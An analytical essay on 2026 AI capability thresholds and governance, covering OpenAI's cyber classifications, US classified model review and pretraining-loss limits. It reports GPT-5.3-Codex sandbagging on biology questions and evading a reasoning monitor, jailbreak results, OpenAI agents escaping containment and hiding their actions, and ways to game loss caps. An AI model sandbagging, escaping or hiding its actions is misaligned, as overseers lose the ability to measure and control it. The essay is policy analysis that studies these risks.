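| Capture the flag | Solve professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Break into web applications through real flaws, without seeing the code | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network | 53% | 80% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for High, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and were tidier than real ones. OpenAI therefore had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but concluded that it couldn't rule this out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, announcing that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

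The external evidence was weaker. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and its *Model Evaluation* found the model "materially similar" to its predecessors. The model didn't complete any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Irregular described the High classification as a conservative way to deploy the model.

Small score differences may also have affected OpenAI's classifications. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, and it used CVE-Bench to test consistency. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench tasks three times each, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about three of 102 runs and could easily be chance. The improvement on Cyber Range is more convincing, although a model passed a scenario there if even one of its 16 attempts succeeded.

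### Proving danger and proving safety

A company can wait for proof that a model is dangerous before restricting it, or restrict it until there is proof that it's safe. The choice matters most when the tests are weak.

Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 100 models, 20 are dangerous, and a test flags 12 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 harmless ones. So 60% of the flagged models are dangerous, as are 10% of the others. A company that restricts a model only if it's at least 90% sure the model is dangerous would restrict none of them, and a company that requires 95% confidence that a model is safe would restrict all of them, so the test result wouldn't change either company's decision.

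Suppose a better test flags 19 of the 20 dangerous models and only one harmless one. Then 95% of the flagged models are dangerous, and almost 99% of the unflagged models are harmless. Both companies would restrict the flagged models and release the rest.

The burden of proof also affects whether a company wants better tests. A better test could spare a company expensive safeguards if it has to prove that its model is safe, but can only lead to more safeguards if the company is allowed to wait for proof of danger.

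OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, despite its doubts, but only after the model had passed all three tests. Earlier models that failed at least one test stayed below High, although OpenAI also considered other evidence. A single test that was too hard or faulty could therefore help keep a dangerous model below the threshold.

Ruling out danger is harder still if a model can underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on biology and chemistry questions, even when nobody had given it a reason to. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one test. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging without being told to.

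### Whether the safeguards are good enough

Treating a model as High does little good if its safeguards are weak. OpenAI requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, calls this standard "super vague" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be.

Hired testers found six jailbreaks for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex that worked on all of their sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that got harmful answers to 78% of a set of cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient, arguing that jailbreaks would be hard to find and that it could detect and ban people who used them. That may be reasonable, but it's hard to say what test result would have led OpenAI to judge the safeguards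 insufficient.

The safeguards also hindered legitimate users. In a set of deliberately difficult prompts, almost two thirds of those OpenAI's monitor flagged as risky were false alarms. OpenAI created a programme to give verified security professionals wider access.

### What OpenAI removed from its framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels. Version 2, from April 2025, dropped Low and Medium because OpenAI hadn't been using them to make decisions. It also introduced five criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to undo.

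Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, highlighted that OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework, a category that had covered mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its criteria and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to ban political manipulation through its usage rules and investigate influence operations.

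Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a response from society didn't excuse OpenAI from responding too. The old Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. Such a model seems able to cause severe harm. Mowshowitz also asked OpenAI's o3 model about OpenAI's argument and got the answer that it was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". Google evidently disagreed with OpenAI as well, because version 3 of its framework covers harmful manipulation.

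OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, which have no High or Critical thresholds, because it said it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. It added long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, to the same list because it thought the threat wasn't yet well enough understood. As a result, ten months later OpenAI had no proper test for this ability, on which it had based its defence against an accusation of breaking the law.

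### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own published framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI also violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI disputes that it broke the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

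For models with High cyber capability, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", to stop the model from causing harm on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging research or evading monitoring. OpenAI hadn't put such safeguards in place to the required standard. It replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

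The text favours the complaint, because the requirement itself has no such condition. The condition appears only in the next column of the table, where OpenAI describes the risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's reading has some basis, since a safeguard is supposed to address the risk listed beside it, but the company published this clarification only when it released the model.

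Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it applied different burdens of proof to the same model. For hacking, it treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it assumed the model was below the threshold because it had no evidence otherwise, though it admitted that it had no robust test and had relied on proxies. There were also signs of autonomy. OpenAI thought the hacking results suggested an improvement, and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would have needed the extra safeguards under either reading.

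OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. In February, the California Attorney General's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

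This time OpenAI had positive evidence. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised the model but weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some security protections. It broke into the official release 12 hours later. In a similar test, Astra gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

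These results are more informative than Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that may have been contaminated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory. A model can't rely on memory in this way to produce a working attack on current software through a previously unknown flaw.

OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" critical systems. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so a stricter reader of the definition could have kept Astra at High.

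The framework calls for a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and let other work continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned run. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a large run restarted on 28 August.

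It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the threshold. The two-week pause was a response to a recent cybersecurity test in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It's also unclear whether OpenAI's partial pause satisfied the framework, because version 2 doesn't define adequate safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

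OpenAI justified the release by citing stronger safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitored the model's reasoning and actions, and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to selected users. In its other categories, OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement.

### Google's alert thresholds

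Google has classified models differently in similar circumstances. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of company tests, describes a Google model that crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but didn't reach the critical level. Google tested it on hacking puzzles at three levels of difficulty and on eight challenges covering skills such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same cybersecurity result, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents.

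OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High after it passed a set of warning tests, while Google reported that its models had passed a warning threshold but remained below the critical level. These labels don't show that Google's models were less capable. The practical difference may also be smaller than it seems, since Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

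Google has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. The latest, version 3.1 from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas alongside the critical ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, considers this an improvement, but criticises the framework for its thin new governance section and its reliance on Google's own judgement.

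### If a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The argument is that if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm but still burden legitimate users.

OpenAI set conditions for relaxing its own safeguards. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also remain more protective than the competitor, a condition it says is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

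The last condition would stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because neither could go below the other. It offers much less protection against a third company that has no safeguards, since almost any safeguards are more protective than none. The main limit would then be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI would judge whether it was met. The clause also weakens the purpose of the 2021 baseline, because a competitor's careless release can change what OpenAI has to do about a High model, even though it doesn't change whether the model counts as High.

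## US federal model review in 2026

OpenAI and Google publish their capability thresholds, although outsiders can't always tell how the companies apply them. In 2026 the US government created its own threshold for reviewing new models and classified it. Most of what the public knows about the review system comes from the executive order that set it up and from how officials treated a few models that summer.

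### What the order defines

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. He gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to determine "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated a 'covered frontier model'".

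The order defines a covered frontier model as any model that scores above a secret threshold on unnamed tests, whereas Executive Order 14110 and the state laws stated their thresholds. The order also mentions only hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would presumably escape review.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director. It's unclear whether the phrase covers only setting the threshold or also classifying each model.

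Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The order doesn't limit how long these partners can have access before the model's public release. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's responses either.

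All of this is voluntary. Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing requirement for new models. But the clause limits only that section, so the government kept the powers it already had. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic.

### What officials cited that summer

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, had come out three days earlier. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't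 reliably tell American users from foreign ones.

The government didn't publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to jailbreak the models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a disagreement over this supposed flaw. The stated concern was therefore about safeguards, and officials cited no public measure of the models' abilities.

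The existence of a jailbreak doesn't distinguish one leading model from another. Testers found several for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example. To compare Fable 5 with that model, an outsider would need to know how long Fable 5's jailbreak took to find and what share of harmful requests it worked on.

On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and the models returned the next day. Anthropic had added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. But officials again cited no capability score, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded them.

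OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June, but the government previewed the model and asked the company to start with a small group. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give 20 partners access, and that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". The request came from two White House offices, although the order puts the NSA's director in charge of the determination. OpenAI agreed, but Cybersecurity Dive reported its objection that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

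The German broadcaster DW linked this delay to the ability of advanced models to find software flaws that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit. Officials gave no public figure for GPT-5.6's level of this capability.

### The reasons for secrecy

On 4 August officials went through the new framework with large AI companies at the White House. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish the framework and that the reason was unclear. According to Fortune (2026), the undisclosed details included which models were covered, the thresholds and the trusted partners.

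In October, after the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents, the government gave formal reasons for withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, for which the government claimed three exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act. These protect classified information (exemption 1), information that another law keeps secret (exemption 3), and internal deliberations and legal advice (exemption 5). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents.

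Classification makes sense for test questions, but it's a less convincing reason to withhold the whole framework. At seven pages, the framework is hardly long enough to contain a set of hacking tasks, and the companies most likely to want to game the tests have already seen it. Protect Democracy had also asked who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the framework rested on, and answering those questions wouldn't help a developer cheat.

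The public also has fewer independent figures to compare with the government's decisions. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the Trump administration had told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing its findings on leading models.

### Is this a licensing system?

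Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. On this view, the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, though no single step created a licensing regime. OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose two products, so it could hardly treat a request about GPT-5.6 as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached much the same conclusion.

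The White House rejects this description. An official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026).

The official's statement fits the text of the order, but it's hard to reconcile with Altman's account of the government approving individual customers. Conner's evidence is also limited, because it comes mainly from two companies in one month, before the framework was finished, and the threat to OpenAI is an inference. I still find the argument persuasive, because a company deciding whether to refuse a request would probably care more about what happened to Anthropic than about the wording of section 3. If a company refused and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence against the argument.

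### Does a hidden test work better?

Secret test questions are harder to game, whether a developer wants a high score or a low one. If the NSA's tests use real, unpatched software flaws, publishing the tests would directly help attackers. IAPS, a policy institute, welcomed the classified benchmarks as part of a more systematic approach to security risks.

Secrecy protects the threshold less well than the test questions, because developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. Suppose a company has its own hacking test, scored from 0 to 100, with results that closely track the government's. It submits a version of its model that scores 50. If the government says that version is covered, the threshold must be 50 or lower, so the company next submits a version that scores 25. Each answer halves the remaining range, and after five answers the company knows the threshold to within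 about 3 points (100 ÷ 2^5).

Real answers would be slower and less consistent than this, and the government could limit the number of requests. But a large company with many versions of a model could learn much more than a start-up with one. Stan (2026) makes a related point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, which is that the big companies have read the rules while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

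A hidden test also doesn't stop a model from sandbagging. A model that recognises hacking tasks can deliberately do badly on them, even if it hasn't seen the ones in the test.

The main problem with secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether the government treats companies alike. In June it forced Anthropic's models off the market with a legal order, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called a "standardless export letter". OpenAI got a request instead and kept some customers. Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous or easier to jailbreak, but the administration was also fighting the company in court over a Pentagon decision to blacklist it. Without published scores, outsiders can't tell whether the difference in treatment came from the models or from the dispute.

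WSGR Data Advisor points out that a developer can do little to challenge a designation when the record is classified and the order defines no standard. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a provider knows the threshold and can submit evidence that its model should be exempt.

The government could keep most of the benefit of secrecy by classifying only the test tasks, and avoid most of the harm by publishing the types of skill it tests, the required score, its reasons for each decision and a way to appeal. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could check that the government treated models with similar results alike. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, but with protections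 against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### An accord with no trigger

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). These include internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*).

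The accord has no capability trigger and applies only to the companies that signed it. This resembles the proposal to regulate companies by their research spending, except that a company can stay out by not signing. Microsoft, for example, attended the August meeting but isn't among the six signatories.

Because the accord has no trigger, developers have no score to manipulate, and it can't become outdated as models improve. The controls could also catch dangers that a hacking benchmark would miss. But their value depends on what the auditors can see and whether a company must act on the findings. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that ignored a bad audit would mainly risk its reputation. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

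### Would two regulators agree on superintelligence?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a much stricter law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. Congress has not passed the bill.

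Sanders and Casar's bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

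The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands. That ability is probably one of the traits, since neither definition includes it.

Suppose one regulator reads these criteria broadly and another reads them narrowly, and both apply them to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system.

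| Criterion | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks | **Banned.** It beats most adults at programming, hacking and answering questions about laboratory work | **Allowed.** It would have to match experts in most fields, including at tasks that need judgement |
| Someone could easily modify it to do so | **Banned.** Better tools and more computing per answer count as easy changes | **Allowed.** Nobody has shown that such changes would close the gap |
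| Could disempower humanity | **Allowed.** Hacking skill alone isn't enough to carry out such a plan | **Allowed.** Same reason |
| Could subvert shutdown commands | **Banned.** A model that can take over an operating system could probably disable an off switch | **Allowed.** It would have to defeat its operator's actual controls in a test |

The regulators agree only on disempowerment, and even there a very broad reading of "undermining the U.S. government" could include hacking federal agencies. On human performance, they disagree about which humans to use for comparison and how many fields count as a broad range. METR's November results could support either regulator, because leading models did much better on checkable tasks than on the few that required judgement.

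The broad and narrow regulators could also disagree about whether ability alone is enough to meet the shutdown criterion. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders's announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and tried to hide what they were doing. The broad regulator might treat such an escape as evidence that a similar model could avoid shutdown. The narrow regulator might reply that escaping a badly secured test doesn't show that a model can resist a determined operator.

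These disagreements matter more here than under the executive order, because meeting a single criterion would make a model illegal. Under the order, a mistaken designation is supposed to lead only to a voluntary review. Heim and Koessler advise attaching lighter duties to cruder measures, which would count against basing a permanent ban on such loose criteria. The proposed regulator could make the criteria more consistent by specifying the human comparison group, the range of tasks and a standard shutdown test, but it would then have to choose its own thresholds.

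## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would leave a regulator to work out how to measure an AI system's overall ability. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. He wanted them to agree not to push it below certain values until they can monitor their models better. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures and replied that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable.

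Both companies want some form of pacing, in which developers deliberately moderate how fast frontier AI advances, but they disagree about which metric to limit.

### How log-perplexity works

During pretraining, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. It gives every possible next token a probability, and researchers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss, is the average

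log-perplexity = −(1 / *N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, so the log-perplexity is 0.80. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to this number, here 2.2, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had faced 2.2 equally likely tokens each time.

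Predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, because a program that knows what usually comes next can store ordinary text in fewer bits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training better and better compressors, and that most other techniques only make use of that intelligence.

OpenAI had relied on this measure for some time. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes from a conversation with that model's team, quotes them as saying that OpenAI's internal code is their best test material because they know it isn't public. Private code avoids most of the contamination that spoils public benchmarks. The team joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

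### The common limits

OpenAI released figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, after which the figure hardly changed for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was close to GPT-4, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Log-perplexity then fell to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 with an unreleased model from November.

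Pachocki says a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7. He doesn't know what they will be, and he thinks current tests might not cover them.

Pachocki also expects the main ways of checking models to get worse over the same range, partly because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. He therefore wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (full passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). An industry standard would set a first limit and specify what developers must achieve before they cross it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

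The proposal has no number for the first limit, since the range from 0.68 to 0.7 is a forecast, and it doesn't specify who would judge whether a company had complied. When critics raised technical problems, several OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal yet. Sam Altman still called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

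*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a commentary for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Companies can't easily compare their loss figures, and loss doesn't measure progress made outside pretraining. Safety teams also can't tell from a loss value what to test for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss value.

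The fourth weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because some text is impossible to predict. A fall from 0.75 to 0.70 would close a third of the remaining gap if that minimum were 0.60, but only a tenth if it were 0.25.

Larsen and colleagues think AI development should slow down right away, so they don't worry much about the missing floor or the lack of a link to specific tests. Those problems affect where to put the limit, and a company that doesn't share their view would presumably want a better reason for any particular number.

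### How fast loss is falling

Two days after OpenAI released the data, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two connected straight lines to the released models and excludes the unreleased November model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

If that model's successors improved at the faster pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, and to 0.68 in four. At the older pace, reaching 0.70 would take nearly a year and a half. A limit in Pachocki's range could therefore start to affect OpenAI's internal models in early 2027.

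METR gives a range of about four to ten around the figure of seven, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Capability indexes, including Epoch AI's and one of METR's own, show no matching break in early 2026. As a possible explanation, three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models may also differ in how well they use many output tokens to solve a problem, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat. OpenAI may have lowered loss and improved this skill at different times. METR had reviewed the researchers' note less thoroughly than its usual research.

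*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then, around March 2026, put two years of accumulated research to use at once in a model code-named Spud. On this account, the older pace was unusually slow, which exaggerates the ratio. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or 0.057 a year, and the 2026 pace is only 2.7 times that average. A forecast that extends the steep line into 2027 may be extrapolating from a one-off catch-up.

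Anthropic's data partly support this. METR added that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who studied METR's time horizons, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact, because the test sample is small and newer models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on code. The heavier training on code may not matter much, since Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models' results on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix correlated strongly. But Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models, and the test sample remains small.

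### Comparing one company with another

Companies cut text into tokens in different ways, which changes the average loss per token even if their models predict equally well. If two models each have a total loss of 200 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) on the same 1,000 bytes of text, the one that cuts the text into more tokens will have a lower average.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
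| Total loss | 200 nats | 200 nats |
| Number of tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, Company B would have to stop and Company A could continue. Dividing total loss by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. He accepts that an adjustment is possible but thinks OpenAI should have included it so that its rivals didn't have to ask for fair treatment.

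Measuring loss per byte doesn't make the companies' figures fully comparable, because they also test on different texts. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's Astra has 0.761, but nobody can tell from these figures which model predicts better. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the texts secret from the developers and get access to their unreleased base models, which are among the developers' most valuable property.

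### The progress that loss misses

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

The figures below come from Kaplan's charts, as reported by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The index is Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI.

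| Model | Loss on its developer's own test text | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

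GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Scores rose by more than 10 points across the three Claude Sonnet models with no change in loss. Among Anthropic's recent models, Fable 5.1 scored almost five points higher than Fable 5, while its loss was only 0.002 lower.

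Reinforcement learning may not explain all of these gaps, since o1 and o3 also use more computing power on each answer than GPT-4o does. This hardly affects Kaplan's argument, because a limit on pretraining loss would also miss improvements from that extra computing.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear regression predicted each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the progress continued without any fall in loss.

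If this carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would. Under a cap, companies would also move people and chips into reinforcement learning, so the remaining half of progress could speed up. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter systems.

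### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise a model's loss while barely reducing its capability. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text.

A less obvious version could get around a limit. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69 and the limit is 0.70. One token in a thousand of the test text is an unimportant symbol, and the developer changes the model to give this symbol a billionth of its former probability. Each occurrence adds ln(10^9), or 20.7 nats, which averages 0.021 per token. The loss rises to 0.71, and the developer may continue. These numbers are invented, but the increase is about as large as a year's progress at OpenAI before 2026.

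Kaplan lists methods that would be harder to recognise as cheating. A developer could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) shrinks at the end of training, add extra training goals, or let the format of the test text drift away from the format the model learned. It could also use text diffusion, which refines a whole passage step by step instead of predicting one token after another. Some of these changes might have good engineering reasons, so an auditor who found one would still have to work out why the developer had made it.

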